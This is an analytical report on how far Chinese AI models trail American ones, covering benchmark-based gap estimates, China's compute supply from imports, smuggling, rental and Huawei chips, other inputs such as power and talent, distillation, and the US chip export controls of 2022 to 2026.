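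In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) converted these abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On this scale, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time. V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

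The gap varies a lot between tests, which a single number doesn't show. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported a shorter gap. It found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and on cyber tasks about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result for cyber tasks, though its *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that on longer simulated attacks GLM-5.2 was closer to Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

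Artificial Analysis publishes scores more often than either government body. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. These scores don't convert directly into months, so in October 2026 the company launched a separate Progress Index, which places models released since November 2022 on a single scale. On this index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The article does not name the American model, so the figure is hard to check.

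Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, instead based its estimate on data from the research group METR, which rates models by the length of task they can complete in half of their attempts. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result and notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models.

| Assessor | Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
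| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all domains | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all domains | June 2026 | 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed models, by task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
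| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber only | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, in EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | October 2026 | 3 months |

### The Chinese releases of 2026

Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot released on 16 July, caused the biggest stir since R1. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had a typical headline, but warned that American laboratories were building newer systems that could restore some of the lead. *China has caught up in frontier AI*, a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of AEI, challenged the common view that the gap was six to eight months.

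The case for near-parity came from Artificial Analysis' index. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, K3 beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 came out in June, so subtracting the release dates gives a gap of two to six weeks. But this method favors K3, which only had to score slightly above GPT-5.5 to be matched with Fable 5. Matching K3 with GPT-5.5, released in April, gives a gap of about three months.

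The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the gap at four months or more, with six as his median guess. He thought K3 probably did better on tests than in practical use, and noted that its published scores all came from its maximum effort setting.

Cyber tests support his caution. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 software vulnerabilities, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so in about 20 cases. K3 still beat GLM-5.2, which was only a month older, on both tests. These results are preliminary and cover only cyber skills, so they don't measure K3's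 overall gap.

Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October, and Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. A few days later Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a new version, and in early November it ranked GPT-6 Astra above K3.1 Pro in all six professional fields it compared, though K3.1 Pro had not become worse.

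K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new index and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). The 12-point gap was out of date within about a day, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place. K3.1 Pro did get the highest score on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves carrying out tasks on a computer's command line.

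The 17 October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's newest model, scored 28 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainers of real software projects would accept a model's changes. This was the best result for any model with published parameters, and higher than the 25.7 percent scored by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But its overall score was 32, the same as GLM-5.3 and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36.

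Qwen4-Max came out in mid-November. Alibaba claimed it rivalled models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not release its parameters, Bloomberg reported. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3.8 Max had ranked well below Kimi K3.1 Pro in all six of Artificial Analysis' professional fields, so the new model would have to be a large improvement for the claim to be true.

### Why the published figures conflict

Estimates of the gap can vary widely even for a single model, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own tests, it was comparable to American models that were two months old. Yaroslavvb's chart puts it 2.2 months behind, and CAISI put it eight months behind. The Decoder noted that the gap was widening in CAISI's results but roughly constant in Artificial Analysis', and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

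The choice of tests explains CAISI's results better than bias does, though Lutnick's remarks make that suspicion understandable. V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not included in its own report. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which someone trying to make DeepSeek look bad would be unlikely to publicize. CAISI may still have slightly overstated the gap for China as a whole, because V4 Pro was not clearly the best Chinese model. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54, V4 Pro scored 52, and GPT-5.5 scored 60.

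The Asia Society's figure is harder to trace. In his spring 2026 essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that the gap was once 12 to 14 months and has narrowed to two or three. He cites "recent market data" but doesn't name a source. Yaroslavvb's chart is the closest match for the lower figure, since its recent gaps range from about two to three and a half months. But its widest gap is 9.8 months, so it can't be the source of the higher figure. Epoch's longest gap, 14 months, would fit better. If Graylin's two figures do come from different measures, some of the narrowing is only a result of switching measures.

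Qian, of the research organisation GovAI, does cite a source, the Epoch index, which she says consistently shows that China is "nowhere close to catching up" in general AI capabilities. The index supports her view that Chinese models have stayed behind, but "nowhere close" is her own judgment and seems too strong for an average gap of seven months. Graylin's figure is probably too low, but both writers could accept that Chinese models are several months behind. They disagree more about whether a gap of that size matters.

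Faster progress also makes it hard to compare gaps from different years. Epoch AI finds that since April 2024 the best score on its index has risen about 90 percent faster than before. An increase in score that took seven months at the old pace now takes only 3.7, so the gap in months could almost halve without Chinese models getting any closer in ability.

Points do not convert neatly into months. Epoch compares its 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. But it equates those 8 points with four months, because other American companies reached higher scores between the two releases.

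Some of the best-known figures measure the gap in test scores rather than time. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gave Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. Such percentages can be misleading when the scale has no natural zero. Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that produces the AI Index, lists ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and Alibaba had 1,449. The difference is under 4 percent, but under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the percentage gap without any change in the votes.

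### Sources of error

**Training aimed at tests** makes the gap look smaller than it is. A model trained on questions like those in a public test improves more on that test than in general ability. American companies can do this too, so it distorts the gap only if Chinese companies do it more or benefit more from it. There is evidence that they do. In the analysis of 17 tests, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved 60 percent of its index to private questions or hidden answers, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models grew from 3 points to 12.

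Removing familiar questions explains part of that increase, but the new index also gives more weight to long practical tasks, which tend to be harder for Chinese models. One of K3.1 Pro's worst results relative to the leaders was on HLE-Diamond, a public test of difficult academic questions, where it scored 37 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 68. Even so, estimates of the gap that rely mainly on public tests, including most of those under four months, are probably too low.

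The true gap is longer than the gap between released models if American companies have stronger models they have not released, and shorter if Chinese companies do. OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it, which gives an idea of how large this effect can be. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Epoch thinks hidden closed models probably make the real lag longer than its four-month estimate.

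Comparing open-weight with closed models can misstate the gap between China and the United States in two ways. It leaves out closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max, which makes China look further behind than it is if those are its best. It also counts American open-weight models, which makes China look closer than it is if the best open-weight model is American. The first error was tiny in 2025, when Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 145.28 on Epoch's index, only 0.02 points above its open-weight Qwen3-235B. The error could be larger now that Alibaba keeps its flagship closed.

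Open-weight models are also less accessible than the name suggests. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best open model overall. A hospital running a model on its own equipment is therefore further from the frontier than the published gap indicates, though this doesn't affect how capable Chinese laboratories are.

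Most rankings use each model's best score regardless of **cost per task**, which usually makes Chinese models look worse than they would to a buyer with a fixed budget. Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis' index at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, but its cost rose from $0.98 to $10.04 per task. A Chinese model that is cheap to run could therefore be closer to the American models people can afford than to those at the top of the rankings.

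The correction does not always favour China. Opus 5.5 at its lowest setting still scored about 35, above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its highest setting. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the test, because a model with cheap tokens (the pieces of text it processes) may need many more of them to finish a task.

**Test settings** have smaller effects, which can widen or narrow the measured gap. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap it found may be larger than the one ordinary users would see. In the mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, it also gave models a prompt written by Z.ai. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt.

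## How do analysts project where Chinese AI is heading?

Analysts usually project where Chinese AI is heading from the inputs to future models, since test scores measure only existing ones. They estimate these inputs (chips, electricity, researchers, data and money), make assumptions about how they turn into capability, and extrapolate. They focus mostly on compute, because chips are easier to count than talent or ideas and because American export controls target them directly.

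A rough calculation shows that a compute gap alone may not predict how far Chinese models lag. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Chris McGuire estimates that the compute used to train a frontier model has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a seventh of its American rival's compute, equally good methods and the same rate of growth. It would reach the rival's present level in about 16 months, the time compute takes to grow sevenfold. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only seven months on average, which corresponds to a compute ratio of about 2.3 to 1. Either the ratio of seven is wrong, or Chinese laboratories make up a factor of three in other ways, such as better methods or distillation.

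### How much compute does China have?

Analysts measure chips in "H100-equivalents" (H100e), named after a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A chip that does half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 0.5 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it undervalues some chips. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, has little arithmetic power but is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

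In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up four sources:

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare notes until they had finished. Corvino still warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

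Without rented chips, China's share falls to about 9 percent. This is close to the customs-based estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only large systems, puts the shares at 75 and 15 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of verified Chinese systems as lower bounds because China discloses little about its systems.

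The ratios people quote also depend on whether they count rented chips. On CFR's podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider said the rest of the world had 10 to 12 times as much compute as China, including cloud access. ChinaTalk's own estimate is 10 to 1 without rented chips but 6 to 1 with them.

**Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, higher than ChinaTalk's, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI has to guess what share of smuggling comes to light, and it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The same known cases imply a total eight times larger at 10 percent than at 80, so the estimate depends more on this guess than on the cases.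 ChinaTalk's figure is also fragile. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

Trade records offer a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling.

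**Rented chips** are the largest and least certain source. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that American law restricts selling advanced chips to Chinese companies but lets them rent the same chips over the internet, even from data centres inside the United States. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 advanced chips in Indonesia.

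King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is roughly all the compute that cloud companies could rent out after serving the American frontier laboratories, so it is a ceiling and not a realistic estimate. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure if press reports are accurate.

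Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their most advanced models in Southeast Asia, so projections that count only chips inside China leave out some of the compute most relevant to frontier AI. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of delays over long connections, but most of the communication in a training run is between chips in the same data centre.

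### From Huawei's chips to a share of American compute

ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei made more than three-quarters of Chinese-made compute, so most forecasts of Chinese production are effectively forecasts of Huawei's output. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026.

That number depends on memory. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 750,000 chips with slower, ordinary memory and 430,000 older 910C chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. It expects the other 320,000 to be a newer model, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM.

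The next step is performance per chip. The new Ascend 950 chips, of which there would be 1.07 million, have about half the arithmetic power of an H100. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 0.77 for the 910C. So Huawei's output is

1,070,000 × 0.5 + 430,000 × 0.77 ≈ 866,000 H100e,

which is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000. Nvidia should sell 5.9 million chips averaging 3.9 H100e each, or 23 million H100e. Huawei would therefore produce 3.8 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

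However, Nvidia's output differs from American compute because some of its chips go to other countries and American companies also use chips from Google and others. If 72 percent of Nvidia's output stayed in the United States, Huawei's production would equal 5.3 percent of that portion. Google's chips added about 3 million H100e in the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and including them on the same basis lowers the figure to 4.7 percent. This conversion is rough, but the result is consistent with King's estimate that the compute China owns in 2026 will be less than 5 percent of what the United States owns.

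Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most:

| Assumption | Huawei's 2026 output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median estimate | 3.8% |
| Huawei makes twice as many chips | 7.7% |
| All Huawei chips fall short of their specifications as the 910C does | 3.0% |
| Huawei has no foreign memory | 2.2% |
| Huawei makes only chips with Chinese HBM | 0.5% |

The third row uses a finding by DeepSeek researchers, which McGuire reports, that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100 in practice. This makes less difference than memory supply, which is likely to matter more in future because Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year.

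Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output, if it relied on Chinese HBM alone. This figure excludes chips with ordinary memory, which account for half of Huawei's units in 2026, although the company's published plans don't include more of them. Measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's share in 2028 would be 3.2 percent. In a very optimistic case for Chinese memory makers, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

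McGuire's December 2025 forecast is a useful test of how well these conclusions hold up. It assumed 400,000 Huawei chips in 2025, with a deliberately aggressive case of 800,000. Epoch AI now estimates the number at 800,000, which matches the aggressive case. Even in that case, McGuire projected that Huawei's compute would be only 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The main assumption was therefore half of Epoch AI's estimate, but the forecast of Huawei's share was still about right because Nvidia makes so many chips and keeps improving them.

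Huawei will find it hard to catch up with Nvidia in performance per chip. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes many of Huawei's processors, lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, and Taiwan's TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area for Nvidia. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's. Huawei also connects far more chips, up to 8,192 in a system due this year, against 72 in Nvidia's standard one. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's most competitive area, although data slows down as it crosses such a large system and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge it.

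Software adds to the difficulty. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run. DeepSeek reportedly trained its later V4 on Huawei chips, which would suggest the software has improved.

Some forecasters expect faster progress. *Escape Velocity*, from the technology consultancy Futurum, projects that Chinese AI processors will break free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028 and that advanced memory will follow in 2028. It cites Huawei's revenue from AI chips, which grew almost fourteenfold between late 2023 and late 2025. Revenue is a poor guide to technical parity, though, because Chinese customers who can't get enough Nvidia chips will buy Huawei's even if they are worse. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Huawei is slightly less than doubling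 its number of chips in 2026, so it could grow quickly and still lose market share.

American and Chinese trade policy could change China's total compute more than Huawei's factories can. McGuire calculates that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the sale would also roughly double ChinaTalk's total for the compute China owns or rents. By early March, however, Nvidia had made only about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers and had stopped to wait for Beijing's approval, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) points out that when chip factories are already full, sales to China also leave fewer chips for everyone else. The ratio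 would then shrink both because China had more chips and because other buyers had fewer.

### Electricity, talent, data and money

Those who think compute gets too much attention can cite JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which compares the United States and China on policy, hardware, models, finance, energy, socioeconomic effects, and military and security uses. It finds that the American lead is meaningful but "narrower, more contested, and more fragile" than most people assume, and that China is gaining where gains are hardest to reverse. The paper's ratings are qualitative and unweighted, so readers can't tell how much cheap electricity should offset scarce chips. Qian argues that China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data contribute little to frontier AI.

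**Electricity** is China's clearest advantage. China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours in 2025 and the United States 4,670. Qian replies that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, that the United States has more per person, and that power is useless for AI without chips. The per-person comparison isn't very relevant, because a data centre needs spare supply. JPMorganChase has better evidence on spare supply, reporting that China has added over 2,500 terawatt-hours of annual generation since 2019 and the United States 221. Average power prices are $0.08 per kilowatt-hour in China and $0.18 in the United States, where new power plants also face long delays.

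Qian's argument about chips is much stronger. Chips and power each limit how much compute a country can use, so extra power helps only when power is the tighter limit. Suppose the United States has 100 units of chips but only enough power to run 80, while China has 10 units of chips and enough power to run 200. The United States would have 8 times as much usable compute as China, instead of 10 times. American power shortages can therefore narrow the gap, but they would have to be very severe to close it.

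The same distinction explains why China looks close to the United States in JPMorganChase's comparison of data centres, which puts US capacity at 53.7 gigawatts and Chinese capacity at 31.9, a ratio of only 1.7 to 1. But these figures measure buildings and power connections for every kind of computing, and the bank cites estimates that up to 80 percent of Chinese data centres may be idle.

People who see a Chinese advantage in talent often mention researchers who returned from the United States, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in American institutions in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States, and Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones.

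These figures are good evidence against a mass return, but they don't cover people who never left China. Chan (2026) told Congress that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. DeepSeek shows that China can train strong researchers at home. China probably has enough talent to stay near the frontier, but Qian argues convincingly that talent and compute are linked, because researchers with fewer chips can test fewer ideas.

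Some observers expect China's surveillance system and large population to provide more training data. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, and that apps such as WeChat keep their content closed to outsiders. The basic training of language models also matters less than it did. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that its share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute will fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent by late 2026, while the share for post-training, which teaches a model to reason, use tools and carry out tasks, will rise from 5 to 55 percent. Post-training needs specialized data, and the Chinese industry that supplies it is still young.

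JPMorganChase's analysts instead expect usage data to help China, because each deployment in a factory or government office produces feedback that can improve the next model. This is plausible for robots and industrial systems but less convincing for open-weight models, since a company that runs Qwen on its own computers doesn't have to send anything back to Alibaba. Schneider expects the two countries to end up about even on data, partly because China has plenty of educated people who can produce and label it.

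The United States has the advantage in **money**. JPMorganChase estimates that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and Chinese companies $98 billion. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. But the American spending depends on investors' confidence that it will pay off. A loss of confidence would probably slow the United States more than China, where the state pays for more of the work.

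McGuire agrees with the optimists about China on most of these inputs, writing that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent and electricity, but still expects the American lead in hardware to decide the outcome. They disagree mainly about whether China's other strengths can substitute for chips.

### More efficient methods

Better methods, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, can partly substitute for chips. A standard language model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work. With sparse attention, the model makes the full comparison only with the tokens that seem most relevant. If it picks 2,000 for each token in a text of 100,000, the number of full comparisons falls by about 96 percent, although picking them also takes some work. Z.ai has adopted the method, and Moonshot has developed a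 different one for texts of up to a million tokens.

The focus on efficiency that Chan describes explains well how Chinese laboratories have stayed close, but it is a weaker reason to expect them to catch up. If a new method doubles what every chip can do, a country with seven times as many chips still has seven times as much effective compute. A method narrows the gap only while American laboratories lack it, and Chinese laboratories usually publish theirs. American companies are also working on efficiency, including by storing numbers in only four bits.

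Efficiency may help China more in running models than in training them. A hospital that needs a good model at low cost doesn't care whether an American company could use the same method to build a better one. Models that take less computing power to run also free up chips for research, which helps a laboratory that has to divide a small supply between its researchers and customers.

### Distillation

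In 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, had run large-scale distillation campaigns, collecting a stronger model's answers to train their own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind described similar campaigns, which Chan says ran through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" theft of AI technology, and the three companies began sharing information to stop it.

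It is much harder to establish how much Chinese models gained from distillation. Neither Chan nor JPMorganChase's analysts estimate how much of any model's ability came from it. Even an exact count of the answers collected would not settle the question, because a few thousand well-chosen answers to hard problems can improve a model more than millions of routine ones.

In his Brookings article, Chan argues that distillation explains only part of Chinese laboratories' progress, because it can improve a model only to a limited extent and because the laboratories have published real innovations, which American AI leaders recognize. The first reason is sound, since a laboratory needs a capable model of its own before it can make good use of another model's answers, and it still needs compute to train that model. The second shows that Chinese laboratories innovate, but not how much of their progress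 comes from innovation. A laboratory could invent a better attention method and also copy an American model's approach to programming.

American companies' attempts to block distillation may provide a better test. If they succeed and the next Chinese models are as close to the frontier as before, Chan is probably right. If the gap grows by several months, distillation was more important than he thinks, unless some other input changed at the same time.

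JPMorganChase's analysts worry that distillation could make any American lead temporary, since a rival can reproduce a new ability for much less than it cost to develop. But a laboratory can't distil a model it has no access to, so distillation doesn't help with models that American companies keep private. It can keep a Chinese laboratory within a few months of the best public American model, but is unlikely to put it ahead.

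### What could widen or narrow the gap?

Qian mentions recursive self-improvement as one way the United States could extend its lead, since the country with the best models would do research faster and so build better models sooner.

Suppose American models are seven months ahead and have just become good enough to double the speed of research. Chinese laboratories continue at the old speed for seven months, until their models reach the same level, and then double their speed too. The gap would still be seven months, but each month would bring twice as much progress, so the difference in ability would be twice as large. If Chinese laboratories got a smaller boost, the gap in months would grow as well.

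A smaller boost is likely, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and development in 2025. That would be about 850,000 H100 equivalents, or 30 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. Chinese laboratories such as MiniMax are also trying to automate research, but they have fewer chips for it.

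Several developments could narrow the gap instead. Large chip imports or a breakthrough in Chinese memory would help most directly. Chinese laboratories could also gain if frontier research ran into diminishing returns, since American companies would then get less from their extra compute. Theft of a leading model's parameters would immediately close much of the gap in models, although China would still have fewer chips to run such models on. Closer cooperation between Chinese laboratories and Huawei could make domestic chips more useful, because laboratories that use the hardware intensively find faults that Huawei can fix. Epoch AI thinks this process is at an early stage.

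A war or blockade around Taiwan could slow AI in both countries without helping China catch up. Nvidia depends on factories there, but Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US economy.

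## How are the assessments used for and against chip export controls?

Estimates of Chinese compute are most directly useful in arguments over export controls, because anyone who concludes that a chip shortage is holding China back has a reason to keep withholding chips. The claim that Beijing wants AGI matters less here than one might expect, since the US government's stated reasons for the main controls don't include it. Where AGI does affect the argument, its timing usually matters more than whether Chinese leaders want it.

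### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the chip rules, says its October 2022 and October 2023 rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. According to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the aim had broadened to delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

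In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for purchases of advanced chips and also controlled model parameters. BIS announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls on China. In April 2025 it required licences for Nvidia's H20, and in July it said it would grant them. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Trump agreed late that year to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers, after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A BIS rule in January 2026 allowed case-by-case approval and gave the US government 25 percent of the revenue.

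By the end of May, BIS had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Far fewer reached China. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), and Beijing let in the first limited batches only in August. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* puts Nvidia's H200 sales to China at $2.4 billion for the three months to October. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that would be 96,000 chips, about a ninth of the number approved. Nvidia stopped the shipments in November (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

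Meanwhile, BIS was closing other routes. On 31 May it confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, an order Lawfare calls the first American export control on an AI model.

On 16 November BIS introduced a rule on rented chips. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will provide more than a set amount of compute to Chinese companies. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which is low enough to cover even a start-up such as INF Tech, which has about 2,300 chips in Indonesia. But BIS will consider applications case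 by case, so a company above the threshold may still get its chips. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

In early December, Congress was still considering two more bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that both have bipartisan support.

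### The premises of the case for controls

The argument for controls has four premises:

1. China seeks advanced AI.
2. An American lead in AI matters.
3. Compute limits how fast China can progress.
4. Controls reduce China's compute by more than they speed up its self-reliance.

Analysts can show that China seeks advanced AI without making any claim about AGI. Chan denies that Beijing is pursuing AGI, but he notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI, and he supports keeping cutting-edge chips from China. A reader could therefore reject the Jamestown Foundation's account of what Beijing wants and still favour export controls.

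How much a lead matters depends on what AI turns out to be. If it is an ordinary military technology, a lead of a few months is useful but temporary. But Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, tells Congress in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026) that the first country whose AI meaningfully speeds up its own improvement will enjoy "a compounding advantage that may never be closed". This is close to a claim about AGI, but it isn't a claim about Chinese intentions, since China could cross that threshold while trying only to build better software for its factories.

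Graylin replies that AI has no finish line and that rivals will copy any advance. He points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But four years would be an enormous lead in AI, so the comparison supports his argument less than he suggests.

Whether compute limits progress depends on how laboratories make models, not on whether they are aiming at AGI.

How much the premise about **self-reliance** matters depends heavily on when AGI arrives, because controls reduce China's compute before the stronger chip industry they provoke can add to it. Suppose, for illustration, that controls deprive China of 30 units of compute a year from 2026 to 2030, but the stronger industry gives it 20 extra units a year from 2031. Someone who expects the contest to be over by the end of 2028 would count a net reduction of 90 units in China's compute. By the end of 2035 the net reduction would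 be only 50 units, and by the end of 2040 China would have 50 units more than it would have had without controls. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about Chinese chips and still disagree about controls because they expect AGI at different times.
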